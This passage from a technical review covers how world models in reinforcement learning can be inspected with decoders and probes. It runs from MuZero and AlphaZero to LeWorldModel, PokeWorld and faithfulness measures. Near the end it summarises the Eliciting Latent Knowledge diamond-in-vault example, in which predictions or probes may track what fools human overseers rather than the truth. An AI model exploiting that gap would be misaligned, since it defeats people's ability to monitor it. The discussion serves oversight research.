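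The environment must have a finite number of states and at least two actions. Its rules must stay the same over time, and every state must be reachable from every other. The agent observes the full state, receives a goal as input, and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. A goal can be a sequence of up to n subgoals, such as getting the block into the second cell and then into the fourth. It can also be a choice between such sequences.

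The theorem requires the agent's chance of reaching each goal to be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.25, this agent has to succeed at least 60% of the time. Let P be the true probability of some transition and P̂ the estimate from the agent's choices. For n greater than 1, the error is then at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

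The method is to offer the agent choices between two incompatible goals. Suppose the floor is slippery and a push moves the block only 70% of the time. We ask the robot to make 100 pushes from the same cell, and let it choose between two goals: the block moves at most k times, or it moves more than k times. The robot's first action shows which goal it has chosen. If k is 40, a competent robot will choose the second goal, and if k is 90, it will choose the first. When we repeat the question with different values of k, the robot switches goals at around 70, which gives an estimate of 0.7 for the probability that a push moves the block.

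An agent that handles longer goals must have learned more accurate transition probabilities. For a transition with P = 0.5, the error is at most 0.1 for a perfect agent that handles goals with n = 51. The same limit holds for an agent that achieves only half the best possible success rate on goals with n = 101. But if P is 0.01, the error could be as large as 0.014 even for a perfect agent with n = 101, which is larger than the probability itself. So an agent can meet the theorem's conditions without having learned much about unlikely transitions.

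The result depends on the agent planning over more than one step. Richens and colleagues also consider an agent that is perfect at goals it must reach with its first action but has no ability beyond that, and they prove that no one could infer anything about the transition probabilities from its choices.

One experiment used a simplified version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Every trained agent failed completely at some goals, so none strictly met the theorem's condition. Even so, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the length of the goals the agents had learned to handle. At least in a small environment, an agent that is competent on average therefore seems to be enough for recovering the probabilities.

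A later paper, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the result to agents that observe only part of the environment, choose some actions at random, or have a narrower range of abilities. A randomised agent's choices still give an estimate of the environment, but a less accurate one.

In the block world, the block and the lamp together have eight states, and each action has only one possible result in each state, so P is always 0 or 1 and the original theorem's error limit is zero. An agent that met the theorem's condition, even for goals of only two steps, would have to encode the lamp because the goals include states in which the lamp is on. An agent trained on a thousand tasks that all ignored the lamp could still drop it. To prevent this, the training tasks must together depend on everything a later task might need, and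 using a large number of tasks doesn't guarantee that.

The theorem also assumes that the agent is already competent, which training on many tasks may not achieve. After training on 45 Meta-World tasks, MuZero succeeded at 77.2% of attempts on those tasks but only 17.7% on new ones. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because MuZero had to infer what each new task was, while the agents in the theorem receive the goal as an input. Because the theorem holds for any training target, it also doesn't show whether predicting rewards, images or latent states would make an agent competent with the least experience.

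## What can be read out of the learned state

Richens and colleagues' method uses only an agent's choices to infer what it has learned. A researcher with access to the network can instead read the latent state directly, along with the states that the dynamics model predicts for actions the agent hasn't yet taken. What the researcher finds depends on both the training target and the tool used to read the states.

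### Two decoders and a probe

A model such as Dreamer already has a decoder, so its states can be turned into images without further training. But the decoder's errors helped to train the encoder, so the images can't show what the state would have held without that training. If a designer adds a decoder to a decision-trained model of the block world and uses its errors to train the encoder, the encoder will learn to store the lamp. The lamp will then appear in the decoded images, whether or not the original model stored it.

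A researcher can examine a model without changing it by fitting a decoder after training, or during training with a stop-gradient that keeps the decoder's errors from affecting the encoder. Anand and colleagues used this approach on ordinary MuZero. The agent plays as it would without the decoder, and the decoded images depend on what the encoder kept without being trained to reconstruct them.

Either kind of decoder can draw things the state doesn't contain. Suppose in every recording the block starts in the leftmost cell with the lamp off, and the robot pushes right until the block reaches the end. The lamp is then off when the block is in the first or third cell and on when it is in the second or fourth, so a decoder can draw the lamp correctly from the block's position alone. To check whether the state contains the lamp, the researcher could encode a frame with the block in the third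 cell and the lamp on. If it doesn't, the decoder will draw the lamp off.

If the recordings contain no such pattern, the result depends on how the decoder was trained. A decoder trained on squared error will draw a half-lit lamp, the average of on and off, so blur is a useful warning that the information is missing from the state. A stronger decoder, such as a video generator, would draw a sharper image with the lamp clearly on or off, but it would be wrong half the time, and there would be no blur to reveal the missing information.

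A probe tests for one quantity at a time, and researchers often fit two kinds of probe for it. One is a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the numbers in the state, and the other is a small neural network. Suppose the state contains two numbers, each 0 or 1, and a lamp is on when exactly one of them is 1. If all four combinations are equally common, no weighted sum predicts whether the lamp is on better than a constant guess of one half, but a small network can learn the rule and be right every time.

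In that case the state contains the information, but the network has to do further computation to extract it. A strong enough network could also find the lamp in the raw camera image, so success with a strong probe shows only that the encoder kept the information. Fitting the same probe to the raw observation helps show how much the encoder contributed.

### MuZero with a decoder

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained a decoder together with MuZero on 9 by 9 Go, 15 by 15 Gomoku (five in a row), and the Atari games Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. During training, the decoder had to reconstruct the observation from the encoder's state and from the states that the dynamics model predicted over the next five steps. For Atari, the researchers gave the decoder's loss 25 times as much weight as in the board games and added a latent-prediction loss like EfficientZero's.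 The states they read therefore came from a modified MuZero.

The first states decoded came straight from the encoder. For positions from late in training, the stones in Go and Gomoku were in the right places. The Atari images mostly had the right outlines, but the ball was missing in Breakout and the ghosts were blurred in Ms. Pacman. Positions from the start of training, which were unfamiliar to the finished agent, were decoded less accurately. Blurred stones appeared in the wrong places, and bricks, ghosts and balls faded or disappeared.

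The latent state probably included the ball even though the decoded image omits it. The agent averaged 359 points in Breakout, which it could hardly have done without following the ball, and its policy and search use only the latent state. The ball covers so few pixels that leaving it out barely raises the decoder's loss. Board games avoid this problem because the observation gives each point on the board its own numbers, so a single stone is never a tiny part of a large picture. Guei and colleagues also attribute the better decoding of board games to their visual simplicity.

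The researchers then applied the dynamics model up to 20 times from a real position and decoded the results. In Go and Gomoku, the images stayed accurate for the first few steps but had blurred by the twentieth. In Atari, errors appeared sooner and mainly affected small or moving things, such as the paddle, the ghosts, the ball and the displayed score. Over whole games, images decoded from very long rollouts still followed the real play in the board games. In Atari, only the five-step predictions followed it, and five steps is as far ahead as MuZero predicts in training.

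They also decoded the positions in one of MuZero's Gomoku search trees, and the legal ones came out clearly. But MuZero checks the rules only at the root, so its search also included impossible positions, with a stone placed on an occupied point or moves made after someone had won. The impossible positions came out blurred, which suggests that blur can mark the parts of a search where the model has no experience. The predicted values stayed accurate for about ten steps beyond the end of a game, so such branches may do little harm to MuZero's play.

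The decoder also helps explain how the agent copes with a flawed model. The search averages many predicted values, and in Go this average was much more accurate than a single prediction after a long rollout, apparently because overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. The agent kept improving with more search in Go and Gomoku, where the decoded predictions were best, but in Breakout and Ms. Pacman its performance fell once the search reached thousands of simulations per move.

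### The price of readability

Guei and colleagues also trained each agent without the decoder's loss, leaving the other settings unchanged.

| Game | With decoder | Without decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Go (Elo rating) | 1,089 | 1,000 |
| Gomoku (Elo rating) | 1,049 | 1,000 |
| Breakout (score) | 359 | 383 |
| Ms. Pacman (score) | 4,529 | 3,733 |
| Pong (score) | 19.7 | 20.1 |

A lead of 89 Elo points means an expected score of about 62% against the other agent. But the Go agent's rating varied by 212 points, from 919 to 1,131, when it was trained with eight combinations of loss weights, and there was no clear pattern. A lead of 89 points therefore doesn't show that a decoder makes MuZero better at Go.

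In Breakout, putting more weight on the decoder may have slightly lowered the agent's score. With the latent-prediction loss on, the agent scored 384 and 382 at the two lower decoder weights, as well as it did with no decoder, but the decoded images were mostly wrong. At the two higher weights, the images were much better, but the agent scored 359 both times, about 6% less. With the latent-prediction loss off, however, the highest decoder weight gave the best score of the four. The paper reports only one score for each setting, so these differences could all be due to chance.

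Any harm to MuZero's performance from making its state readable was too small to detect in these games, which agrees with Hamrick and colleagues' earlier result. However, adding a reconstruction loss made LeWorldModel worse at Push-T. A designer who only wants to inspect a model can avoid this risk by fitting the decoder separately, but the images may then be less accurate, as Anand and colleagues found in Chaser.

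### When predicted and encoded states diverge

MuZero's latent states come from two sources, the encoder and the dynamics model, and a decoder or probe fitted to states from one may not work on states from the other. De Vries, Voskuil and colleagues tested whether the two sources agree in *Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021). They trained small agents, with latent states of four or eight numbers, on Cart Pole and on MountainCar, where a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. The MountainCar agent observed the car's position and velocity directly, so they could plot every true state next to its latent state.

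After training, the latent states formed a curved surface on which the grid of positions and velocities was still largely recognisable, though stretched or squeezed in places. States were close together if the car could move quickly between them. Some states with similar positions and velocities were far apart because the car had to take a long detour to get from one to the other. MuZero had recovered most of the true state from reward, value and policy targets alone. However, position and velocity both matter for reaching the goal in this task, so the result doesn't show how MuZero handles irrelevant detail.

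De Vries and colleagues then plotted one successful run as two paths through the latent space. They produced the first path by encoding every observation, and the second by encoding only the first observation and using the dynamics model to predict the later latent states. Both paths represented the same drive up the hill, but they passed through completely different parts of the space, a result the researchers saw repeatedly. MuZero's loss doesn't require the two paths to match, as long as the right rewards, values and policies can be predicted from both.

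A decoder fitted only to the encoder's states could produce meaningless output from a predicted state that is good for planning. In one test, the agents saw the true state only once every several steps and relied on predictions in between. All of them still solved MountainCar with one observation every ten steps, so their predicted states contained what the task required. One version kept succeeding with up to 200 steps between observations, though the researchers ran this test only once.

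That version had an extra loss that pulled each predicted state towards the encoding of the actual next observation. The researchers also tried a decoder trained on the predicted states. Both brought the two paths closer together, the extra loss more than the decoder. Neither improved performance on Cart Pole. On MountainCar, where reward comes only at the goal, both helped the agent learn faster but didn't change its final performance. Guei and colleagues used a similar latent loss, and it made their decoded Breakout images much clearer.

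### Human concepts in AlphaZero

The best evidence that decision training can leave a readable state comes from AlphaZero, which learned chess entirely from games against itself, without human games or labels. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) fitted probes for chess concepts to every block of the network at many points during training. The concepts ranged from simple ones, such as whether a player has a passed pawn (one that no enemy pawn can stop), to mobility and an overall evaluation of the position.

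The probes were linear and sparse (most of their weights were zero), which limited how much they could compute on their own. They recovered many of the concepts reliably. For many concepts, probes fitted to the network's raw input did worse. That input describes the board exactly, so it already determines whether a pawn is passed, and better results from the later layers therefore suggest that the network had computed the concept. The network developed the concepts in much the same way in a second training run.

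McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict AlphaZero's value estimates from the human concepts. Early in training, the estimates depended mostly on material, the pieces each side has left. King safety and mobility became important much later.

AlphaZero searches with the true rules of chess, so its network never has to predict the next position. The results show what an encoder can learn from value and policy targets, but not whether those concepts could still be read from the state over a rollout of a learned dynamics model. AlphaZero's input is also an exact list of pieces and squares, which is far easier to learn from than a camera image.

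The probes didn't recover the concepts completely, and they could detect only concepts the researchers had chosen in advance. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) presents evidence that AlphaZero's games contain features absent from human games. It describes a method for extracting new concepts from the network without naming them beforehand, and a test of whether four leading grandmasters could learn to apply those concepts from example positions. The method is still limited to concepts that lie along a single direction in the network's internal state.

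### Pictures from LeWorldModel

Latent-predicting models have no decoder, so Maes and colleagues fitted one to LeWorldModel for inspection only. It outputs 784 image values for every number in the state, so most of the picture has to come from the decoder's own weights. These can store details that stay the same in every frame, such as the colour of the table or the shape of the block. The images therefore show what the state contains only through the details that change correctly from one frame to the next.

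The researchers encoded three frames, ran the model forward through a list of actions, and decoded each predicted state. On Push-T, the agent and the block moved much as they did in the real recording. In the task with a 3D robot arm and a cube, the decoded images showed the overall scene and the cube's movement correctly but gradually lost the gripper's angle. Images decoded early in training showed mainly features that change slowly, the same tendency that Sobal and colleagues found with their three dots.

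They also measured prediction errors, which requires neither a decoder nor a probe. When an object suddenly jumped to a random place, the gap between the predicted and the encoded state rose sharply in all three environments. The rise was smaller and not statistically significant when an object suddenly changed colour. This suggests that the state represents position more strongly than colour. Colour may be of little use to a model if objects keep the same colour throughout the recordings.

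### What the probes recover

Three groups have probed the states of LeWorldModel and related models on Push-T for the agent's location and the block's location and angle. *Fast LeWorldModel* (Gao and Xu, 2026) changes the dynamics model to predict each future state directly from the current state and all the actions up to that point, rather than from its previous prediction. *Delta-JEPA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces SIGReg with a loss that requires the actions taken between two states to be recoverable from the difference between those states.

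The table shows the correlation between each probe's predictions and the true values, where 1 is perfect. The first number in each cell is for a linear probe and the second for a small network.

| Tested by | Model | Agent location | Block location | Block angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maes and colleagues | PLDM | 0.955 / 0.993 | 0.938 / 0.994 | 0.745 / 0.972 |
| Maes and colleagues | LeWorldModel | 0.974 / 0.998 | 0.986 / 0.999 | 0.902 / 0.990 |
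| Maes and colleagues | DINO-WM | 0.977 / 0.999 | 0.997 / 0.999 | 0.979 / 0.995 |
| Gao and Xu | Fast LeWorldModel | 0.976 / 1.000 | 0.987 / 1.000 | 0.828 / 0.995 |
| Zhang and colleagues | PLDM | 0.996 / 1.000 | 0.974 / 0.997 | 0.998 / 1.000 |
| Zhang and colleagues | LeWorldModel | 0.991 / 1.000 | 0.979 / 0.999 | 0.998 / 1.000 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Delta-JEPA | 0.998 / 1.000 | 0.929 / 0.994 | 0.995 / 1.000 |

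The quantities that matter on Push-T can be recovered from the learned states of all these models, although none was trained to reconstruct images or predict rewards. Differences between the models are harder to interpret because they can depend on the probe. A linear probe recovers the block's angle better from LeWorldModel than from Fast LeWorldModel, but a small network recovers it better from Fast LeWorldModel. Gao and Xu conclude that Fast LeWorldModel, which is their model, stores the angle accurately but in a less direct form.

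The two sets of results for PLDM and LeWorldModel also disagree. Linear probes located the agent more accurately with LeWorldModel in Maes and colleagues' tests, but slightly more accurately with PLDM in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Zhang and colleagues trained the models for 50 passes through the data instead of 10, and used PLDM's official settings instead of the ones Maes and colleagues chose. The same method can therefore get a different probe score when it is trained differently.

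Correlation can also be high when errors are large, because errors of scale or offset don't affect it. With DINO-WM, the linear probe for the agent's location had a slightly higher correlation than with LeWorldModel, but its squared error was 36 times as large.

The disagreement is much wider in the cube task. This table gives correlations for the small-network probes.

| Quantity | LeWorldModel (Maes) | LeWorldModel (Zhang) | PLDM (Maes) | PLDM (Zhang) | DINO-WM (Maes) |
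|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube position | 0.999 | 0.885 | 0.999 | 0.971 | 0.998 |
| Cube rotation | 0.164 | −0.076 | 0.106 | 0.904 | 0.304 |
| Gripper rotation | 0.213 | −0.100 | 0.117 | 0.927 | 0.917 |
| Joint velocity | 0.386 | 0.035 | 0.536 | 0.595 | 0.852 |

Probes recovered little about rotation from LeWorldModel's state in either study, which fits the decoded images. Maes and colleagues suggested from their own results that compact states have trouble with fine rotation whatever the training method. The later study gives evidence against this, since probes could recover both rotations from PLDM's state. Part of the reason may be that PLDM's full loss includes a term for recovering the agent's actions, which Maes and colleagues set to zero weight. But Delta-JEPA also learns to recover actions, and the probes recovered almost nothing about rotation from its state.

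The joint velocity result for DINO-WM shows why probe results in general need careful interpretation. DINO-WM's encoder processes one still image at a time, so it can't measure speed. The probe may have predicted speed from the arm's pose, since a scripted controller was used to make the recordings and probably moved the arm in similar ways each time. Those predictions could fail if the arm moved differently.

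A failed probe doesn't prove that information is missing. In Zhang and colleagues' cube tests, a small network predicting joint velocity from LeWorldModel's learned state had nearly four times the squared error of a linear probe. The network can represent any weighted sum that the linear probe can, so it should be able to do at least as well. It probably fitted accidental patterns in its training data that didn't carry over to the separate test recordings.

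High probe scores don't guarantee good planning. On Push-T, Delta-JEPA reached the goal in 89.1% of attempts and LeWorldModel in 84.5%, although the block's location was easier to recover from LeWorldModel. In Two-Room, the small network recovered the agent's position almost perfectly from both, but Delta-JEPA succeeded every time and LeWorldModel only 74.9% of the time. The models differed more when Zhang and colleagues probed for movement instead of position. From the difference between two successive states, a linear probe recovered the agent's movement with a correlation of 0.992 for Delta-JEPA and 0.765 for LeWorldModel. Movement may be more relevant to planning than position, because a planner compares the effects of different actions.

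### Checking an imagined outcome

If predicted states can be decoded, a person or a vision-language model can check a plan before the agent carries it out. The planner decodes the states it predicts for its chosen plan, and the reviewer can reject the plan if, for example, it ends with a cup on the floor. Scardecchia and Yang's automated judge similarly scored robot policies inside generated videos.

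The check works only for outcomes that both the state and the decoder represent. A picture from a model like LeWorldModel might correctly show that a cup will end up on the shelf, but not whether it will be upright. The decoder has to draw the cup in some orientation, and it may draw it upright because most cups in the recordings were. The judge would then approve the plan based on a detail that the decoder added.

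LeWorldModel's planner can evaluate up to 9,000 plans on Push-T before it acts, and a person could look at only the last of these. A probe takes little enough compute to run on every plan, so a designer could fit it to a single quantity, such as the distance between the gripper and a glass, and discard any plan in which that distance becomes too small. The designer would have to fit and test the probe on predicted states as well as encoded ones, because the two can diverge.

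## Whether the readable state is accurate and used

Being able to read a quantity from the latent state doesn't show that the model predicts it correctly or that the agent uses it. A probe may recover whether the lamp is on from the robot's latent state even though the dynamics model wrongly predicts that the lamp will stay on and the robot's choices never depend on the lamp. Most of the probes and decoders described so far tested only what researchers could read. Several groups have since tested whether models correctly predict and use what their states contain.

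### Two conditions for a faithful model

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, define a faithful model for environments without randomness. Let f(s, a) be the state that follows s after action a, let r(s) be the latent state that the encoder produces when the environment is in state s, and let P be the dynamics model. The model is faithful if

P(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a)) for every state s and action a

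r(s) ≠ r(s′) whenever s and s′ are different states

Under the first condition, predicting in latent space gives the same result as taking the action in the real environment and encoding what follows. The second condition requires the latent state to keep every difference between states.

In the block world without its random screen, a model that stores only the block and moves it correctly meets the first condition but not the second, because its state is the same whether the lamp is lit or unlit. A constant state also meets the first condition. A model that stores both objects but predicts that the lamp never changes meets the second condition but not the first.

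This is a much stricter standard than value equivalence, which lets a model drop anything that doesn't affect the relevant values. A decision-trained model can therefore be unfaithful and still be ideal for its task. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider require the whole state because they want a model that works for any task defined on it.

### Latent rollout consistency

To test the first condition, they encode the start of a recorded episode, apply the dynamics model to the recorded actions, and compare the predicted latent state with the encoding of what actually happened. They call the score latent rollout consistency (LRC). For a single latent number z at a horizon of H steps, it is

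LRC(H) = 1 − Σ(z − ẑ)² / Σ(z − z̄)²

Here ẑ is the prediction, z̄ is the average of z over all test episodes, and the sums run over those episodes. If z is 0, 1 and 2 in three episodes and the model predicts 0, 1 and 1, the score is 1 − 1/2 = 50%. A perfect model scores 100%, a model that always predicts the average scores 0%, and a model that does worse than that scores below 0%. If the latent state contains several numbers, those that vary more have more weight in the score.

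A state that has lost most of its information can be easy to predict, so a high score is not enough. The researchers also train small networks, called probes, to recover the environment's true state from the learned state. If the probes succeed, that supports the second condition but does not prove it.

The first test of these measures used a planner with the true CartPole simulator as its model. In this version of the task, the agent has to swing a pole upright by moving a cart. Adding noise to the simulator's predictions lowered both reward and LRC, but the probes still recovered the state perfectly because the encoding hadn't changed. When the predictions were exact but the encoder was noisy, LRC could collapse while reward stayed high. A low LRC can therefore come from errors in either the predictions or the encoder, and a planner that observes the scene again after every action can tolerate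 some of these errors.

### High reward with inaccurate rollouts

The main experiments used DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel on CartPole, Pendulum (swinging up a single pole) and Reacher. The true state in these tasks consists of three to six numbers. The researchers trained separate versions of every model on camera images and on the true state, with four training runs each, and tested the rollouts on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task.

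Models trained on images could earn high rewards even when their rollouts were inaccurate after a few steps. *world2vec* (Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for the same three systems. The LRC column shows the average across tasks, one second ahead. The highest possible reward is 1,000.

| System, trained on images | LRC | Pendulum reward | Reacher reward | CartPole reward |
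|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 52.3% | 668 | 792 | 899 |
| TD-MPC2 | 15.5% | 911 | 744 | 894 |
| LeWorldModel | 0.0% | 5 | 69 | 171 |

DreamerV3, which reconstructs images, and TD-MPC2, which does not, both earned high reward despite poor rollouts. DreamerV3's rollouts were more accurate, but the two systems differ in too many other ways to attribute this to reconstruction. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that the policy and value networks may make up for a poor dynamics model. LeWorldModel has neither network, so it depends more directly on its rollouts.

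The test puts DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 at a disadvantage because they learned from their own play but had to predict the results of random actions. MuZero's model was also less accurate for actions its agent rarely took. But this disadvantage can't fully explain the low scores of DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 with images, because the versions trained on the true state had it too and did much better. When predicting ten steps ahead on CartPole, DreamerV3 scored 95.2% with the true state and 63.8% with images, while TD-MPC2 scored 97.4% and 29.6%.

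LeWorldModel did best of all with the true state as input. Its LRC on CartPole was 99.9% after 30 steps, and it earned a reward of 757. The paper's abstract claims that none of the models solves its task by faithfully modelling the dynamics, which seems too strong for this version. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider had to write this version themselves because the original LeWorldModel accepts only images. They also helped its planner by replacing latent distance with a cost that a probe read from the predicted states.

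### Missing velocities and harder observations

Probes fitted to the models' states usually recovered positions well, with errors mostly between 0 and 7% of those of a control network trained on shuffled answers. Velocity errors were 3 to 22% of the control's, and were much larger for models trained on images than for those trained on the true state. Prediction errors also grew at high speeds, where small mistakes have large effects a few steps later.

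If missing velocities are the problem, supplying them should improve the rollouts, so the researchers retrained the CartPole models on images plus the true velocities of the cart and pole. At test time, the models received velocities only at the start of each rollout and had to predict the rest. TD-MPC2's LRC after ten steps rose from 29.6% to 80.8%, and LeWorldModel's rose from 96.7% to 99.6%. DreamerV3 didn't benefit, perhaps because the velocities entered through its encoder but not through the forecast it makes before each frame.

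Better rollouts increased reward only slightly. LeWorldModel's reward rose from 151 to 178, still far below the 757 it reached with the true state. Swinging up the pole takes a long sequence of coordinated actions, so a model that is accurate for a fraction of a second may not be good enough for planning it.

The researchers then tested whether images are hard because they scramble the state. They passed CartPole's true state through one to three layers of an artificial network before giving it to LeWorldModel. The network was invertible, so it preserved all the information, including the velocities. LeWorldModel solved the task with one layer but failed with two or three. Its position error was about 0.5% with one layer and over 1.5% with two, so a state that looks almost fully readable may still be too inaccurate for planning.

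These environments are tiny, and nothing in them is random or irrelevant to the physics. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider chose them as minimal tests, reasoning that a model that can't learn accurate dynamics here is unlikely to learn them somewhere harder. They present the results as counterexamples to the idea that good control implies an accurate model, not as a conclusion about all world models. They excluded video generators such as Genie 3.

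### Hidden physics in PokeWorld

Everything in CartPole's state affects how the scene will look within a few frames. Other physical properties matter only in particular situations. In *What Can Latent World Models Know?* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a simulated robot finger pushes objects that look identical but differ in mass, drag and stiffness. Drag determines how quickly a gliding object slows, and mass determines how much a push changes its speed. Stiffness determines how sharp the force is when the finger hits the object, but has very little effect on how the object then moves.

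Their environment, PokeWorld, lets them vary what a model receives separately from what it must predict. Every model in the table received images and learned to predict its own latent state 1, 4 and 16 steps ahead, with SIGReg to prevent collapse. Some also received readings of touch and the finger's motion, and some had to predict those readings. The scores measure how well a linear probe recovered each property, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

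| Extra inputs | Extra prediction targets | Mass | Drag | Stiffness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 0.13 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| touch and motion | none | 0.21 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| none | motion | 0.17 | 0.09 | −0.01 |
| none | touch | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| none | touch and motion | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| touch and motion | touch and motion | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| A network trained to estimate the properties from all the inputs | – | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.78 |

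Linear probes found no information about the object's stiffness in the latent state of a model that received every touch reading but didn't have to predict touch, but they found some in that of a model that had to predict touch without ever receiving it as an input. Using small neural networks as probes gave the same pattern. The last row shows that the inputs contained far more information about all three properties than the probes could find in any of the latent states.

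Tan and colleagues attribute this to the loss. Squared error is lowest when a model predicts the average outcome, so knowing a property helps only if it changes that average. Stiffness hardly changes the object's later positions, so storing it does little to help a model that predicts only those positions. But stiffness does change the peak force, which a model that predicts touch has to get right. When they excluded all moments of contact from the touch loss, the stiffness score fell to zero.

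How far ahead a model predicts matters for the same reason. An object's speed barely affects the next frame but has a large effect 16 frames later. In a group of models trained on images alone, those that predicted only the next latent state had a velocity score of 0.30. Adding predictions at 4 and 16 steps raised it to 0.64. Making three separate predictions of the next step instead, with the same total weight in the loss, raised it only to 0.39.

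Replacing latent prediction with image reconstruction did not make stiffness readable either. The score was −0.01 with images as the only target and 0.57 with touch prediction added. Each score comes from a single training run, but the results suggest that neither reconstruction nor latent prediction does much to make a model keep a property that has little effect on the camera image.

They also tested the idea on recordings from a real robot arm. A network that received force readings but was trained to predict only latent states had a force score of −0.16 on new tasks. An untrained network of the same kind scored 0.91, so training had made the force harder to read. When the network was also trained to predict force and the arm's position, it scored 0.88. On this robot, unlike in PokeWorld, predicting force without receiving it as an input didn't help.

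PokeWorld is two-dimensional, and its models have only about five million parameters. Larger models might keep more by default.

### Properties that are readable but unused

Tan and colleagues test whether a forecast depends on a property by dividing the property's effect on the forecast by its effect on the real outcome. If each extra unit of drag shortens an object's real glide by 10 centimetres and its predicted glide by 5, the ratio is 0.5. A ratio of 1 means the forecast changes with the property as much as it should, and 0 means it does not change with the property.

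One model's forecasts for freely gliding objects followed drag almost exactly, with a ratio of 1.04, even though a linear probe recovered drag much less accurately than a network trained on the raw observations. The poor probe score therefore didn't mean that the model ignored drag.

Another model had the opposite problem. It was also trained to predict state-variable targets, which are extra quantities from the simulator's true state. For drag, the target was the change in the log of the object's speed over four steps. A gliding object's speed falls by a constant proportion in each interval, so this change equals the drag multiplied by a fixed negative number. After this training, the probe recovered drag almost perfectly on glides, yet the model predicted that objects with more drag would glide further.

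The next table compares readability and use in harder tests, where models had to predict the results of chosen actions. These models also received the object's position and velocity.

| Property | Probe score, ordinary targets | Probe score, state-variable targets | Forecast ratio, ordinary targets | Forecast ratio, state-variable targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
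| Drag | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Stiffness | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.72 |

State-variable targets made mass and drag much easier to read but changed the forecasts far less. Stiffness did well on both readability and forecasting because the models already had to predict peak force. The targets didn't make predictions about mass more accurate. For the difference between pushing and leaving the finger alone, the relative error was 0.72 with the targets and 0.68 without them. Both are worse than the 0.51 that would come from always predicting the average effect of a push.

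Much of this problem lay in the network that makes the forecast. The researchers froze the model trained with state-variable targets and trained two new forecasting networks on its latent state. The first, trained to predict future latent states, had an error of 0.34, and giving it the object's true properties hardly helped. The error was 0.19 for the second, which was trained on the difference between pushing and not pushing. Training the second network required running the simulator twice from the same starting point, which isn't possible with ordinary recordings of a real robot.

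The same forecasting method also reached an error of 0.19 on a frozen model without state-variable targets, but the ratio for mass was only 0.06, compared with 0.60. Two models can therefore have the same average error even if only one uses mass much.

### Changing the state to see what depends on it

Another way to test whether a model uses the information a probe can read from its latent state is to alter that state. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Event-Conditioned Diagnostics of Kinematic, Contact, and Object-Permanence Structure*, trained three kinds of network to predict the movements of simulated objects from their positions and velocities. They used a probe to find a direction in each network's internal state associated with contact between objects. When they removed the part of the state along this direction, predictions around collisions got worse in all nine networks.

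Almost any damage to a network could make its predictions worse, so they compared removing the contact direction with removing random directions. Removing the contact direction did more harm on average than any of the controls, which is fair evidence that the networks used it. They repeated the test with a direction associated with hidden objects. Removing it also made predictions worse, but removing a matched random direction did slightly more harm. The probe had therefore found information about hidden objects, but the test didn't show that the networks relied on that direction.

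These networks took no actions, so the test concerns only forecasts. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas Bush, Stephen Chung and colleagues (2025) studied the choices of an agent that learned to play Sokoban from reward alone and had no separate dynamics model. Linear probes could read from its internal state where it was going to move and which way it would push the boxes. When the researchers changed the state along the directions the probes had found, the agent changed its route to match, so the probes had found plans that affected its actions.

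This is stronger evidence than the probes of AlphaZero's chess concepts, because the researchers changed the state and observed the effect on behaviour. It shows that training on reward alone can produce an internal state that people can read and alter. But the result concerns the agent's plans in a puzzle where nearly everything on the board matters, so it doesn't show that such an agent would keep a record of a lamp that never affected its reward.

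### What the camera would record

Even a model that predicts perfectly may mislead the people who inspect it. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, explains why with the example of a diamond in a vault. An AI system predicts what the vault's camera will record after a sequence of actions, and people use the predicted video to decide whether the diamond will be safe. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera, the correct prediction is a video in which the diamond still appears to be in the vault.

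A decoded frame shows what the camera would record, which can differ from what is true. If a thief replaces a diamond with a photograph of it, an accurate frame will still appear to show the diamond. More accurate reconstruction doesn't help, because the decoder should produce this misleading image. The latent state may still contain the missing information. To predict what the camera will show if the photograph falls, the model must represent that the diamond is gone.

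This suggests fitting a probe to the latent state to predict whether the diamond is in the vault. People have to label the training examples, and they can label only the cases they understand. The probe might learn to predict whether the diamond is there, or whether a person watching the video would believe that it is. The two predictions match on every example that people labelled correctly and differ only when the video fools people. The training data therefore doesn't favour the first, and a high score on ordinary test data doesn't show which one the probe learned.

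In the block world, suppose someone tapes a photograph over the camera lens. The photograph shows the block in the rightmost cell, but the block is really in the leftmost. If the photograph was there before the first frame, the camera produces the same images wherever the block is. No encoder that receives only those images can tell where the block is, so the model fails the second condition for faithfulness whatever its training target. If earlier frames showed the block itself, or showed someone putting up the photograph, an encoder with memory could still keep track of the block.

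A second source of information would help in both cases. If a switch under the rightmost cell produces the reward, the reward will be 0 while the image shows the block there. Training a model to predict both favors storing the block's real position. If a program computes the reward from the same camera image, the photograph will make the reward wrong too, and a decision-trained model is no better protected than one trained on images.

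PokeWorld's touch sensor similarly reveals a property that the camera barely shows. The model must be trained to predict the touch readings, since supplying them as an input wasn't enough. More sensors make deception harder but don't remove the objection, because even a complete set of readings is still a record of what the sensors would detect, and someone could interfere with every sensor.

### Training on the true state

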